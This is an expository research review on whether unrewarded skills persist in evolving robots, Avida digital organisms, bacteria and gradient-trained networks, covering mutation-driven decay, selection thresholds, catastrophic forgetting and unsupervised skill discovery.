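A robot with fixed weights inherits the skill itself, while one with plastic weights may inherit only a way of acquiring skills. Soltoggio and colleagues point out that people learn to read and drive although neither activity existed while humans were evolving, so humans must have evolved a general capacity to learn. Two experiments with plastic networks show that rewarding varied behaviour can help later, but neither tests whether an individual keeps a particular skill.

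Soltoggio and Jones (2009), in *Novelty of Behaviour as a Basis for the Neuro-evolution of Operant Reward Learning*, evolved simulated agents in a maze with two successive forks and four end points. Each agent made 200 journeys in its lifetime. In one set of populations, agents earned 0.2 for every journey that reached any end point without a crash. In the other set, visiting an end point cut its bonus to 0.1. The bonus then recovered to 0.15 on the next journey, to 0.175 on the one after, and so on, so agents earned more if they kept changing destination.

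The agents evolved a single link that made them turn the same way at every fork when varying their turns made no difference. When varying them helped, the agents evolved plasticity rules that kept changing a network weight, so they turned left on some journeys and right on others. They did this without any feedback about which end point was best.

After 100 generations, Soltoggio and Jones moved all the populations to the same new task. One end point now held a reward of 1 and the other three held 0.2, and the large reward moved about every 50 journeys. The agents also got a new sensor for the size of the reward, which evolution had to connect to the rest of the network. Changing destination no longer had any value in itself. An agent that always went to the same place or chose at random would average 0.4 per journey. To do better, an agent had to search for the large reward, keep returning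 to it, and start searching again when it moved.

Populations that had evolved to vary their route learned to do this in fewer generations. This surprised Soltoggio and Jones, because an ideal agent searches on only about 10 of its 200 journeys and returns to the same place on the rest, which looks more like what the other populations had been doing.

Soltoggio and Jones also offered a more modest explanation. Agents that had evolved to turn only one way had to evolve the other turn before they could search at all, so the advantage may have come from being able to turn both ways rather than from a tendency to explore. A third set of populations could test this if its agents evolved to turn left or right on a signal but never needed to vary their route by themselves. In either case the benefit is transfer, measured in generations. But varied behaviour was part of the solution to the new task,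 so the experiment did not test whether it persists when it has no use.

The other experiment, in *Novelty Producing Synaptic Plasticity* (Yaman, Iacca and colleagues, 2020), used mazes with two rooms separated by a closed door. The agent has to press a button in the first room to open the door, then go through it to reach a goal. It senses only whether there is a wall to its left, to its right or straight ahead, so it can't see the button.

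Yaman and colleagues evolved the rule that changes an agent's weights, not the weights. Each agent started with random weights and had 500 attempts of 250 steps. After each attempt, the rule adjusted every weight according to how often the two neurons it connected were active together or separately. Evolution favoured rules that made the agent do as many different things as possible in its lifetime, which is close to the intra-life novelty of Curiosity Search. The record of an attempt was the sequence of squares the agent visited, with a mark wherever it pressed. Pressing in a new place therefore counted as new behaviour, but pressing the button earned no extra credit. Opening the door was useful because it gave the agent new squares to visit.

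Agents using the best evolved rule and a network with no hidden layer got into the second room in 7 of 12 trials and reached the goal in 2. When Yaman and colleagues instead replaced the weights with random ones after every attempt, no agent got through the door.

They then tried the evolved rules in three mazes not used during evolution, with 25 trials in each. The large network in these tests had 50 hidden neurons, and its rule had evolved on networks with 15. The table gives the number of trials in which the agent entered the room with the goal.

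| New maze | Small network, evolved rule | Small network, random weights | Large network, evolved rule | Large network, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 17 | 8 |
| 2 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 18 |

The rule clearly transferred for the small network. For the large network, it helped in the first maze, but neither the rule nor random weights got an agent through the door in the second, and the rule was hardly better than random weights in the third. The large network still produced a new behaviour in almost every attempt in all three mazes, so novelty as Yaman and colleagues measured it was evidently not enough to get an agent through the door.

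The agents' way of searching transferred, but the door skill did not, because every trial began with new random weights. If an agent pressed the button on attempt 200, its learning rule changed its weights straight afterwards, and evolution had selected that rule for producing something different on the next attempt. Yaman and colleagues counted the trials in which an agent got through the door, not how often it could do so again, so a single lucky press would be enough to count.

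### The experiment that is still missing

Stanton and Clune's simulator already has most of what a proper test of retention would require. The test would start with three groups of robots. The first would evolve under *f = t* for 2,000 generations, as before, in mazes containing doors of all four colours. The second would evolve under *t + d*, and the third under *f = t* in the same mazes without doors. All three would then take the isolated door test, with the stricter rule about the first output and with random networks for comparison. The first group would count as having learned to open doors of a given colour only if it opened them clearly more often than both the random networks and the third group did.

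Next, the experimenter would remove the doors from every maze and continue evolution under *f = t* for another 2,000 generations, with mutation at its usual rate. The door sensors would read 0, and the door outputs would have nothing to open. The skill would then earn neither direct nor indirect reward, so a mutation that broke the link from the red sensors would not lower a robot's fitness.

The whole population would retake the door test every 100 generations, and the results would not affect which robots reproduce. Testing only the best explorer could be misleading, because a few robots might keep the skill after most had lost it. The score for each colour should be reported separately.

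Two more sets of populations, copied from the tiles-only group when the doors are removed, would make the results easier to interpret. One would continue in mazes with doors, to show how much the test score fluctuates while the skill is still useful. The other would reproduce at random, with the same mutations but no selection, to show how fast mutation alone destroys the skill. If the robots in doorless mazes lost the skill as fast as the randomly reproducing ones, selection for exploring would not be protecting it. If they kept it much longer, the skill would probably depend on part of the network that is also used for exploring. Comparing the groups that evolved under *t* and *t + d* would show whether the extra point per door made the skill more durable.

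Finally, the experimenter would return the doors to the old mazes, add doors to new ones, and count how many generations each population needed to open them reliably. The comparison group would be the robots that had never encountered a door, since they would have had just as long to learn to steer. If the tiles-only robots failed the retest but relearned faster than this group learned, they would have kept something that the door test alone could not detect.

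## Theory of when an unrewarded skill should last

Simple arithmetic gives a rough forecast of whether a door skill will last in a robot population that keeps evolving after the doors are removed. The forecast depends on how often mutations break the skill, whether the same parts of the genome do anything else useful, and whether having the skill lowers a robot's fitness. Agents that learn by gradient descent need a separate explanation, because disuse alone doesn't change their weights.

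### How fast a useless skill decays

Suppose robots with the skill leave exactly as many offspring as robots without it. In each generation, mutations break the skill in a fraction *u* of the offspring of skilled parents, and no mutation restores it. A share 1 − u of the skilled lineages still has the skill after one generation, and (1 − u)² after two. After *t* generations,

expected share with the skill = (1 − u)^t

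We can estimate *u* for a population of computer programs with 100 instructions each and an average of 0.1 mutations per genome per generation. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* (Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski, 2015) used this mutation rate for programs that copy themselves and compete. Each instruction then mutates with probability 0.001 per generation. If the skill needs 10 instructions, all ten escape mutation with probability 0.999^10, or about 0.99, so *u* is about 0.01. The share of programs with the skill halves when 0.99^t = 0.5, which gives *t* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69 generations. After 458 generations, only 1 per cent still have it. A lineage would have about one chance in 26 million of keeping a useless skill for 1,700 generations.

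The formula assumes that any mutation in the ten instructions destroys the skill. This overstates the damage in a neural network, where a mutation usually changes a weight only slightly. A robot whose red output leads the others by 0.9 can lose 0.2 of that lead and still open red doors, so the skill may survive several mutations before it fails. Later mutations may also repair it. If mutations restore the skill in a fraction *v* of unskilled offspring, the share with the skill levels off at v/(u + v) instead of falling to zero. With *u* at 0.01 and *v* at 0.001, that is about 9 per cent.

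The formula also describes an average over many runs, and a single run can differ a lot from it. If a mutation that improves steering arises in a robot that has lost the door skill, that robot's descendants may take over, and the whole population loses the skill within a few generations. The skill spreads with the mutation if the robot still has it. An experimenter who ran the population only once could easily mistake either outcome for the general rule.

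### How much benefit is enough to keep it

A skill with some indirect benefit has selection working against its decay. Say that robots without the skill leave 1 − s offspring for every one left by a robot with it. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, analyse a model of this kind with two genotypes, where the fitter one can mutate into the other but not back. The fitter genotype persists if

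w₁(1 − μ₁) > w₂(1 − μ₂)

where *w* is the number of offspring and μ the fraction that mutation removes from each genotype. For the door skill, w₁ is 1, w₂ is 1 − s and μ₁ is *u*. Further mutations in the unskilled robots don't matter here, so μ₂ is 0. The condition becomes 1 − u > 1 − s, or simply s > u.

We can also work out how many robots will lack the skill once the population settles. If their share is *q*, the average number of offspring is 1 − sq. From one generation to the next, the skilled share is multiplied by (1 − u)/(1 − sq). It stops changing when sq = u, so

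share without the skill = u/s

When *u* is 0.01, a tenth of the robots are unskilled if the benefit is 10 per cent, and half are unskilled if it is 2 per cent. At 1 per cent or less, the skill disappears. Bull and colleagues stress that the fitter genotype becomes steadily rarer as the threshold approaches, rather than disappearing suddenly.

This result holds for a large asexual population. Bull and colleagues note that a finite population behaves similarly only if its size times the mutation rate is well above 1. Stanton and Clune's populations had 125 robots, so a *u* of 0.01 gives 1.25. A population that small could lose a mildly useful skill by chance and never get it back without mutations that restore it. Biologists call the accumulation of such losses Muller's ratchet. According to the review *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, the ratchet occurs only in finite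 populations, whereas the threshold depends only weakly on population size.

The benefit *s* is measured in offspring, not points. If an algorithm lets only the top-scoring half of a population reproduce, one extra tile can raise a robot near the cut-off from no offspring to two, but it doesn't change the number for a robot far above the cut-off. But for most robots, a door with 30 new tiles behind it probably gives an *s* far above any plausible *u*. The theory therefore predicts that door opening will last indefinitely when only tiles earn points, as long as the doors stay in the maze.

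### Shared parts protect a skill, and costs remove it

Some skills bring no benefit but depend on parts of the genome that do. Suppose that 8 of the 10 instructions behind a useless skill are also essential for copying the program. A mutation in any of those eight ends the line, so only mutations in the other two can leave descendants that survive without the skill. Among surviving lines, *u* is therefore about 0.002 instead of 0.01, and the skill's half-life rises from 69 generations to about 347. If all ten are essential for copying, the skill lasts as long as the program can copy itself.

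This protection can work in only one direction. Ostrowski and colleagues studied programs that perform logical operations on numbers. In their ancestral programs, every instruction needed for the operation OR was also needed for a more complex operation, EQU, but EQU also needed some instructions that OR did not. Selection for EQU should therefore preserve OR, while selection for OR leaves the instructions that only EQU needs exposed to mutation. A simple skill that is part of a complex, rewarded one is much better protected than a complex skill built on a simple, rewarded one.

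The maze robots' door skill has little of this protection. Signals from the red-door sensors may pass through hidden units that also help with steering, but the links from the sensors to those units carry no signal when there are no red doors. The links from the hidden units to the red output only open red doors. In mazes without doors, mutations can therefore damage both ends of the pathway without lowering the robots' fitness.

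A skill can also be harmful. If robots with the skill leave 1 − c offspring for every one left by a robot without it, their share *p* changes in each generation to

p(1 − c)(1 − u) / (1 − cp)

If *u* is still 0.01 and the skill reduces its carriers' average number of offspring by 5 per cent, the share of the population with the skill falls from 100 per cent to half after about 32 generations and to 1 per cent after about 105. With mutation alone, this would take 69 and 458 generations. Random drift in the numbers of offspring can remove the skill from one run and spread it in another, but the reproductive disadvantage favours its loss in every run.

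An unrewarded skill may lower fitness directly, for example by making a robot spend time in front of doors. It may also lower fitness by using parts that another skill needs, for example if a hidden unit would serve steering better with different weights. Biologists call this kind of conflict *antagonistic pleiotropy* and distinguish it from *mutation accumulation*, the slow decay of something useless. To tell whether a skill decayed or was lost because it lowered fitness, an experimenter can find the mutation that broke it and measure how that mutation affects the number of offspring. A neutral mutation suggests decay, and a beneficial one suggests that the skill lowered fitness.

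A harmful skill can persist for a while if it shares parts with a useful trait. Evolution can remove it only through a mutation that breaks the skill and leaves the useful trait intact, and such mutations may be rare. But Ostrowski and colleagues found that selection against a skill could usually separate it from a rewarded one, so sharing parts slows the loss but seldom prevents it permanently.

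### Why gradient learning forgets differently

In gradient learning, a *loss* measures how badly the agent does on a task. In reinforcement learning, the loss can be the negative of the expected reward. The *gradient* lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Training subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient from the weights, which lowers the loss.

When training moves to a new task, the step follows the new gradient and ignores the old one. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives the standard approximation for what happens to an earlier task. With steps along the new gradient, it becomes

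change in old loss ≈ −η · (old gradient · new gradient)

The dot between the gradients means that we multiply them weight by weight and add up the products. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) calls a positive sum "transfer" and a negative sum "interference".

A network with two weights, *a* and *b*, can illustrate every case. The old skill requires *a* = 1 and has a loss of ½(a − 1)². The agent has partly learned it, with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5, so the old loss is 0.020 and its gradient is (−0.2, 0). The table shows one step with η = 0.1 on each of three new tasks, where the loss is half the squared error.

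| New task requires | New gradient | Dot product | *a* after the step | Old loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | (0, −0.5) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.020 |
| a + b = 2 | (−0.7, −0.7) | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.008 |
| a + b = 0 | (1.3, 1.3) | −0.26 | 0.67 | 0.054 |

Learning *b* = 1 does not affect the old skill, because it changes only *b*, which the old skill does not use. Learning *a* + *b* = 2 improves the old skill, and learning *a* + *b* = 0 damages it. If training on *a* + *b* = 0 continues until the new loss reaches zero, *a* ends at 0.15 and the old loss at 0.36, eighteen times its starting value. The agent could have solved the new task and kept the old skill perfectly with *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, but the new loss is zero for every solution with *a* + *b* = 0, so it does not favor that one.

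The approximation works only for small steps, and it fails for a fully mastered skill. At *a* = 1 the old gradient is zero, so the formula predicts that no new task will change the old loss. But a step on *a* + *b* = 0 from there moves *a* to 0.85 and raises the old loss from zero to 0.011. This increase comes from the curvature of the old loss, the way it rises on either side of its lowest point.

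Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured how much slope and curvature each contribute to forgetting in small image classifiers that learned one pair of classes and then another. After 20 steps of new training, the slope accounted for 10 to 35 per cent of the estimated damage to well-learned tasks, and curvature for the rest. When a network had only half learned the old task, the slope's share was 57 per cent if each task had its own outputs and 23 per cent if the tasks shared them. A dot product near zero therefore does not guarantee that a mature skill is safe, because curvature can still cause damage.

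Sharing has a different effect here than in evolution. In Kwapong's three well-learned set-ups, networks with separate outputs for each task lost an average of about 1 percentage point of accuracy on the old task, while those with shared outputs lost between 19 and 35 points. Riemer and colleagues point out that sharing weights makes both transfer and interference possible. A rewarded trait protects a skill that uses the same parts only while the trait needs those parts to stay as they are, and a new task often requires them to change.

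### Why an unused weight stays where it is

Mutations in an evolving population affect used and unused genes alike, but plain gradient descent changes a weight only if that weight affects the current loss. If a robot never sees a red door, its red-door sensors read zero, so the gradient of every weight that leads directly out of them is also zero, and those weights stay the same even after a million steps. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) states more generally that tasks with entirely separate blocks of weights cause no first-order forgetting in each other, however many steps training takes.

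Several common features of training do move unused weights. *Weight decay* shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step to keep weights from becoming extreme. If the fraction is 0.0001, a weight of 1 shrinks to (1 − 0.0001)^t after *t* steps, which has the same form as the decay of a useless gene. Unlike the gene, which fails by chance, the skill fails at a threshold. If the red output's lead comes from that weight alone, it falls below the necessary 0.69 after about 3,700 steps, and the door stays shut from then on.

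Noise can move a weight in either direction. If training adds a random change of typical size 0.001 at each step, the weight will typically be about 0.1 from where it started after 10,000 steps. Reinforcement learning can produce such noise by itself. Suppose a maze no longer has doors, but the policy still turns its door outputs on at random, with probabilities set by its weights. If the red output happens to be on just before the robot is rewarded for reaching new floor, REINFORCE makes that output more likely in that situation, although it didn't help earn the reward. These accidents cancel out on average, but in any one agent they add up to a random walk. The weights that feed the red output can therefore drift much as an unused gene does, while the weights from the door sensors stay the same.

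### What reward-free skills guarantee for a later task

A skill that lasts may still be useless for the next task. The best-known theoretical result on this covers agents that learn a collection of skills without outside reward. *Diversity is All You Need* (2018) describes a typical method. The agent receives a skill's label as an extra input and learns to visit different states under different labels. The method maximizes the *mutual information* between skills and states, which measures how much the states reveal about which skill the agent is using.

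*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) examines how well skills learned without reward prepare an agent for a reward it learns about only later. It describes each policy by the share of time the policy spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all states, of its share of time in each state times the reward there. The achievable sets of shares form a shape with flat sides and corners. Because expected reward is a weighted sum of the shares, every reward has a best policy at one of the corners, and every corner is best for some reward.

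Skills that maximize mutual information all lie at corners, so each is the best possible policy for some later reward. Under a mild condition, however, the method finds at most as many distinct skills as there are states, while the number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is at most 10 skills for up to 1,048,576 corners. An agent that only picks its best skill will therefore fall short of the optimum for many rewards, and training more skills past the limit just produces duplicates.

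The positive result concerns the average of the skills. Eysenbach and colleagues treat it as a starting point from which the agent adapts to the new reward, and they charge for adaptation as follows:

cost = reward still missed after adapting + KL(adapted shares ‖ starting shares)

The *KL divergence* measures how far the adapted shares are from the starting ones. A proof shows that no achievable starting point has a lower loss under the worst possible reward than the average of the skills.

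If a robot can go to any of three chambers and stay there, and travel time is ignored, the method finds three skills, one per chamber. Averaged over these skills, the robot spends a third of its time in each chamber. If a large reward then appears in one chamber, the penalty for moving there completely is ln 3, or about 1.10. A robot that started out spending 80 per cent of its time in the red chamber and 10 per cent in each of the others would do better if the reward were in the red chamber, but would face a penalty of up to ln 10, or about 2.30, if it were in either of the others.

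The proof needs strong assumptions. The set of states is finite, the later reward depends only on the state, and the agent maximizes mutual information perfectly. The skills don't share weights, so they can't interfere with each other. Eysenbach and colleagues also call their model of adaptation idealized, because the agent adjusts its shares of time directly, without exploring or working out which weights to change.

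The theorem also assumes that the environment stays the same when the reward arrives, so it doesn't cover a robot that moves to a new maze. It further assumes that the agent still has its skills then, whatever training came in between. Curiosity Search doesn't maximize mutual information, so the theorem doesn't apply to the maze robots at all.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) showed that picking the best existing skill also guarantees some reward on average. If the later reward in each state is an independent draw from a bell curve centred on zero, the best skill earns on average at least the mutual information divided by about 2. In the three-chamber example, with the rewards scaled as the theorem requires, this guaranteed minimum is about 0.54. The best skill actually averages about 1.47, while a skill picked at random would average zero.

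The guarantee fails if the later rewards vary mainly in ways that the skills don't control. It also fails when states are continuous. For example, a robot might learn a thousand skills that each stop at a different point, with the points a millimetre apart. An observer with perfect instruments could tell the skills apart, so the mutual information would be high, but any reward that changes smoothly across the room would be nearly the same for all of them. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) describes newer methods that avoid this weakness by rewarding skills for reaching states that are far apart.

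### Predictions that experiments can check

If the doors disappear and evolution continues to select for floor coverage alone, the robots should lose their door skill and keep their steering. Populations that reproduce at random should lose the door skill at least as fast, and the difference between the two rates gives an estimate of how many of its instructions the door skill shares with steering. In the example where they share eight of ten instructions, the door skill's half-life would be 69 generations under random reproduction and 347 under selection for floor coverage. Experiments with digital organisms come closest to this test. A useless skill would count against the theory if it shared no parts with a useful skill but lasted far longer than its half-life under random reproduction.

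For agents that learn by gradients, what the new training requires should matter much more than how long it lasts. A long period on a task that doesn't change the door weights should do little harm, apart from weight decay and noise, but even a short period on a conflicting task could ruin the skill. In one of Kwapong's runs with shared outputs, accuracy on the old task fell from 99 to about 16 per cent within tens of steps. Fine-tuning studies, which train a finished network further on something new, can test this prediction by varying the task and the length of training separately.

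An objective can also shift without anyone changing it. For example, a curiosity reward stops rewarding an agent for opening doors once the result is no longer surprising. Agents trained on curiosity alone should therefore sometimes learn a behaviour and then drop it, particularly if the behaviour that leads to the next surprise depends on the same weights.

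## Experiments that take the reward away

Researchers test retention most directly by rewarding a skill until an agent has it, stopping the reward, and measuring the skill again after more evolution or training. These experiments can't show whether agents acquire skills without a reward, since most of the skills were directly rewarded at first. The results apply to incidental skills only if those skills share parts with useful ones in ways similar to the once-rewarded skills.

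Most of the evidence comes from Avida, a software platform for evolving computer programs. Its runs last thousands of generations, and experimenters can trace a program's whole ancestry and test the effect of each mutation in it.

### Programs that earn processor time

An Avida population consists of small programs that copy themselves. Each program has a genome, a list of instructions that runs on the program's own simulated processor. Copying sometimes introduces errors. In a full population, each new copy replaces another program, so programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. A program can get more processor time by performing logic functions on numbers from its environment. The experimenter decides which functions earn extra time.

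These functions work on binary numbers, bit by bit. With inputs 0101 and 0011, OR gives 0111, because it outputs 1 wherever at least one input has a 1. AND gives 0001. EQU outputs 1 wherever the two inputs agree, so it gives 1001. The programs have a built-in instruction only for NAND, which is the reverse of AND and so gives 1110. They have to build the other functions from it. According to Ostrowski (2005), in *Adaptation and Specialization in Biological and Digital Organisms*, EQU takes at least five NANDs and 19 instructions in all. One way is to use three NANDs to calculate OR, a fourth to calculate the NAND of the inputs, and a fifth to combine the two results. In the example, 0111 NAND 1110 is 1001. A program that uses this method has to calculate OR on the way to EQU.

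Ostrowski and colleagues started from two ancestral programs that could each perform several functions, including OR and EQU, once per reproductive cycle. The reward for a function was its weight (5 for EQU, 3 for OR and 2 for AND) multiplied by the number of times a program performed it. A program that performed EQU three times therefore got 15 times as much processor time as an otherwise equal program that never performed it. Some environments also punished a function. If AND was punished and the same program performed it three times, its multiplier fell from 15 to 9.

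Each pair of functions had four environments. Two rewarded one function and ignored the other, and two rewarded one and punished the other. Each environment had 100 populations of 3,600 programs, with an average of 0.1 mutations per genome per generation. The runs lasted 100,000 *updates*, Avida's unit of time. Descendants of the first ancestor went through an average of 11,223 generations, but those of the second went through only 2,845 because they spent more time on calculations and so reproduced more slowly.

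### Why OR survives and EQU disappears

Ostrowski and colleagues chose these two ancestors because, in an earlier study published in 2007, their descendants had always kept OR even though only EQU earned processor time. The table covers the ten populations from the first ancestor in that study and shows how many times each population's most common program performed each function per reproductive cycle.

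| Population | OR | EQU | Other functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 361 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | OR-NOT, once |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | NOT, once |
| 4 | 101 | 101 | none |
| 5 | 32 | 62 | NOR, twice |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | none |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | none |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 10 | 44 | 130 | none |

All ten populations kept OR and EQU. Seven kept no other function, and the other three each kept one more. Programs that performed EQU many times also tended to perform OR many times, with a correlation of 0.81. In the larger experiment that followed, OR disappeared from 3 of 100 populations descended from the first ancestor and from 2 of 100 descended from the second.

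By disabling the ancestor's instructions one at a time, Ostrowski and colleagues established the overlap described earlier, in which EQU needs every instruction that OR needs. Selection for EQU therefore protected OR, so OR's survival doesn't show that a useless skill can last. (NAND is missing from all ten populations, although they all use the NAND instruction, because a program gets credit for a function only if it outputs the result.)

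The opposite experiment is a cleaner test of retention. When only OR earned processor time, EQU disappeared from all 100 populations, whichever ancestor they came from. When only AND earned processor time, EQU also disappeared from all 100 populations descended from the second ancestor. OR and AND each used only some of EQU's instructions, so the rest no longer did anything useful.

This is what the decay formula predicts. With about 100 instructions in a genome, each instruction has about a 0.001 probability of mutating per generation. Suppose EQU needed just one instruction that OR didn't, and any change to that instruction broke EQU. The probability that a lineage kept EQU for 11,223 generations would then be 0.999^11,223, or about 1 in 75,000. Over the 2,845 generations of the second ancestor's descendants, it would be about 6 per cent, and each additional unshared instruction would lower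 it. Mutation alone could therefore have removed EQU from nearly every population. Performing EQU also took time that the program could have spent copying itself, which may have sped up the loss, but we can't tell whether it did from the number of populations that ended without EQU.

### Separating functions that share parts

When Ostrowski and colleagues rewarded EQU and punished OR, all 100 populations from each ancestor lost OR but kept performing EQU about as often as when OR was not punished. So EQU did not permanently depend on OR. Avida programs can calculate the two functions separately, but there was little selection for separating them until OR was punished.

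AND was harder to remove. Among populations that descended from the second ancestor and earned processor time for EQU, only 1 in 100 lost AND when it was ignored, and 47 in 100 lost it when it was punished. The other 53 still performed AND, even though it reduced their processor time.

To find out why, Ostrowski and colleagues looked for the mutation that first removed AND in each of the 47 populations, and could measure its effect in 46. All 46 mutations raised fitness in the environment that penalized AND. But in an environment that neither rewarded nor penalized AND, 32 of them would have lowered fitness, 9 would have made no difference and 5 would have raised it. Presumably most ways of breaking AND also damaged EQU or something else the program needed. In 27 of the 46 cases, AND disappeared through a double mutation, although only about 5 per cent of the steps in a lineage would involve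 more than one mutation by chance. Probably neither mutation would have been an improvement by itself.

Populations that evolved where AND was punished eventually performed EQU an average of 343 times per cycle, compared with 261 times where AND was ignored. They were also fitter when Ostrowski and colleagues moved them to the environment that ignored AND. An unrewarded skill can therefore persist because the first step towards losing it would make a program worse, even if programs without the skill could eventually do better. Keeping AND probably held back many of the populations that retained it.

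### Decay or conflict

In the earlier study, also a chapter of her dissertation, Ostrowski used the programs' full ancestry to tell whether functions had decayed through disuse or disappeared because losing them raised fitness.

The study began with a program that could copy itself but perform no functions. Its descendants first evolved in populations that rewarded all nine functions, and Ostrowski took the most common program from each of ten populations. These ten *generalists* could perform between six and nine functions, including EQU. Ostrowski then used each generalist to start ten new populations, which evolved for another 100,000 updates with only EQU earning processor time.

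Every population became fitter in the new environment, and in 95 of the 100 the most common program performed EQU more often than its ancestor had. But only 7 populations lost every function except EQU. The losses depended heavily on the ancestor, and getting better at EQU didn't require losing more of the other functions. Populations from one ancestor kept a fairly wide range of functions and still had the second-highest average for EQU.

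For each function missing at the end of a run, Ostrowski found the mutation that had removed it and measured how that mutation affected fitness when only EQU was rewarded. If the mutation raised fitness, she attributed the loss to conflict. Otherwise, she attributed it to accumulated mutations. Beneficial mutations spread more easily than neutral ones, so she also compared how common they were among the mutations that removed a function and among the other mutations in the same lineages. For eight of the ten ancestors, they were more common among the mutations that removed a function, and the difference was highly significant for seven of these. For the other two ancestors, the difference went slightly the other way and was not significant.

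Conflict therefore removed functions more often than we would expect if losing them had no effect on fitness. The comparison measures this excess, not the share of all losses due to each cause. Ostrowski's broad definition of conflict includes both mutations that improve EQU by reusing another function's instructions and mutations that save processor time by stopping a useless calculation. In the second case, the function and EQU may share no instructions. The maze robots' door outputs would be much less prone to this second kind of loss, because switching on a red output where there are no doors takes no time away from exploring.

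Bacteria that evolved in the laboratory show how the answer can depend on the length of an experiment. Cooper and Lenski tested populations of *Escherichia coli* that had lived for 20,000 generations with glucose as their only carbon source. The review *The problem of mediocre generalists* describes how the bacteria had lost much of their ability to use other nutrients, mostly early on, while they were quickly adapting to glucose. Populations with unusually high mutation rates had not lost more than the rest. Both findings suggested that adapting to glucose conflicted with keeping the ability to use other nutrients.

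Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, came to the opposite conclusion about the same long-running experiment. They used a different growth test on a wider range of nutrients and included bacteria from generation 50,000. By then, the populations with high mutation rates had lost more function, as the decay explanation predicts. Both the test and the time span differed, so the disagreement may have more than one source. Slow decay would be easy to miss in a shorter experiment, while conflict can remove a function as soon as a beneficial mutation spreads.

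Adapting to one nutrient does not always impair growth on others. Ostrowski also studied *E. coli* populations that had just acquired their first beneficial mutation in glucose. Most of these mutations also affected growth on other nutrients, generally for the better.

These bacteria's abilities still tend to weaken after long disuse. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* describes tests of 12 *E. coli* lineages against 15 antibiotics after up to 50,000 generations without exposure to any. By a strict criterion for change, the bacteria had become more sensitive in ten times as many cases as they had become more resistant.

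### A mating signal without a preference

Some skills are useful only because of how others respond to them. In *Context matters*, Weigel, Testa and colleagues (2015) gave sexually reproducing Avida programs two new instructions, one for sending a mating signal and one for receiving signals. A receiver stored the last eight signals and chose the sender with the highest *merit*, the number that determines a program's processor time. The strength of this preference was 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 per cent, and populations ranged from about 340 to about 7,100 programs. Runs lasted about 700 generations.

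The signal survived at every strength of preference except zero. Above zero, a stronger preference made no significant difference to how much signalling the populations lost. This fits the threshold in the simple theory of selection and mutation, where a skill stays common if its benefit is much larger than the rate of damaging mutations.

With the preference set to zero, the outcome depended on whether programs could mate without a signal. If they could, receivers mated at random and the signal no longer helped its sender. Signalling then declined substantially, especially in small populations, where chance has more influence. If programs needed a signal to find a mate, removing the preference stopped them from mating and the populations soon died out, which is not an example of a skill decaying through disuse.

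Weigel and colleagues describe the unneeded signal as selectively neutral, but sending it still used processor time, so selection may have helped to remove it. Mutation alone would have removed it fairly quickly. The copy mutation rate was 0.75 per cent. If that is the chance of an error in each copied instruction, a single signalling instruction has a half-life of about 92 generations, and only about 0.5 per cent of lineages would still have the original after 700. New mutations could also restore the signal, since it needs only one instruction, whereas a function like EQU would be much harder to rebuild.

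### Rewards that come and go

A skill may also lose its reward only temporarily, as it would for robots whose doors disappeared every few generations and later returned. Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019) tested this in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, using programs that could already perform EQU and another logic function, XOR. Performing XOR always made a program's processor 8 times faster. In one treatment, performing EQU made it 32 times faster during half of each cycle and had no effect on speed during the other half. In a harsher treatment, programs that performed EQU in the second half ran 32 times slower. Each cycle lasted about 30 generations, and the populations went through 200 cycles. Control populations always got both rewards.

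Under the harsh treatment, EQU disappeared abruptly whenever it was punished and returned quickly when it was rewarded again. When the reward was only withdrawn, the number of programs performing EQU dipped and then recovered, and the dips grew deeper as the experiment went on.

The mutation rate helps explain the dips. Each instruction had a 0.00075 probability of mutating per generation, and EQU needs at least 19 instructions. If any mutation in those 19 breaks the function, about 19 per cent of lineages lose it in an unrewarded half-cycle of 15 generations. Over the experiment, the populations in both changing environments evolved to use more instructions for EQU, so more mutations could break it. Canino-Koning and colleagues also suggest that programs may have benefited from dropping a complicated, unrewarded calculation.

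The recovery is weaker evidence of relearning than it may seem. If about four-fifths of the programs can still perform EQU when the reward returns, a 32-fold increase in speed lets their descendants replace the others almost immediately, without any program having to evolve the function again. To measure savings, meaning faster relearning, an experimenter has to start with programs that have lost the function.

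Canino-Koning and colleagues made every possible single mutation in the most common program of each population, selected the mutants that had lost the EQU function, and mutated those once more. Mutants of programs from both environments with changing rewards regained EQU more often than mutants of control programs, even when simple reversals of the first mutation weren't counted. The programs from the changing environments also lost EQU more easily.

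Old code may account for a small part of these savings. The programs still contained intact instructions that had once contributed to EQU but no longer did anything because a mutation elsewhere had disabled the function. A new mutation might bring them back into use. In a statistical model, the numbers of working and disused EQU instructions together explained only 47 per cent of the variation in how easily EQU returned, and the disused instructions contributed only a small part of that.

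Populations under the harsh treatment also discovered more functions that had not been rewarded. They had discovered a median of 28 functions from a larger set of 77 before the experiment began rewarding that set, compared with 22 in the other groups. Canino-Koning and colleagues suggest that the repeated shifts carried these populations through many different genomes. But a function counted as discovered once at least four of the 3,600 programs performed it at once, so these discoveries may not have lasted. When the new functions began to earn rewards, populations that continued under the harsh treatment discovered fewer of them than populations for which the EQU reward merely came and went.

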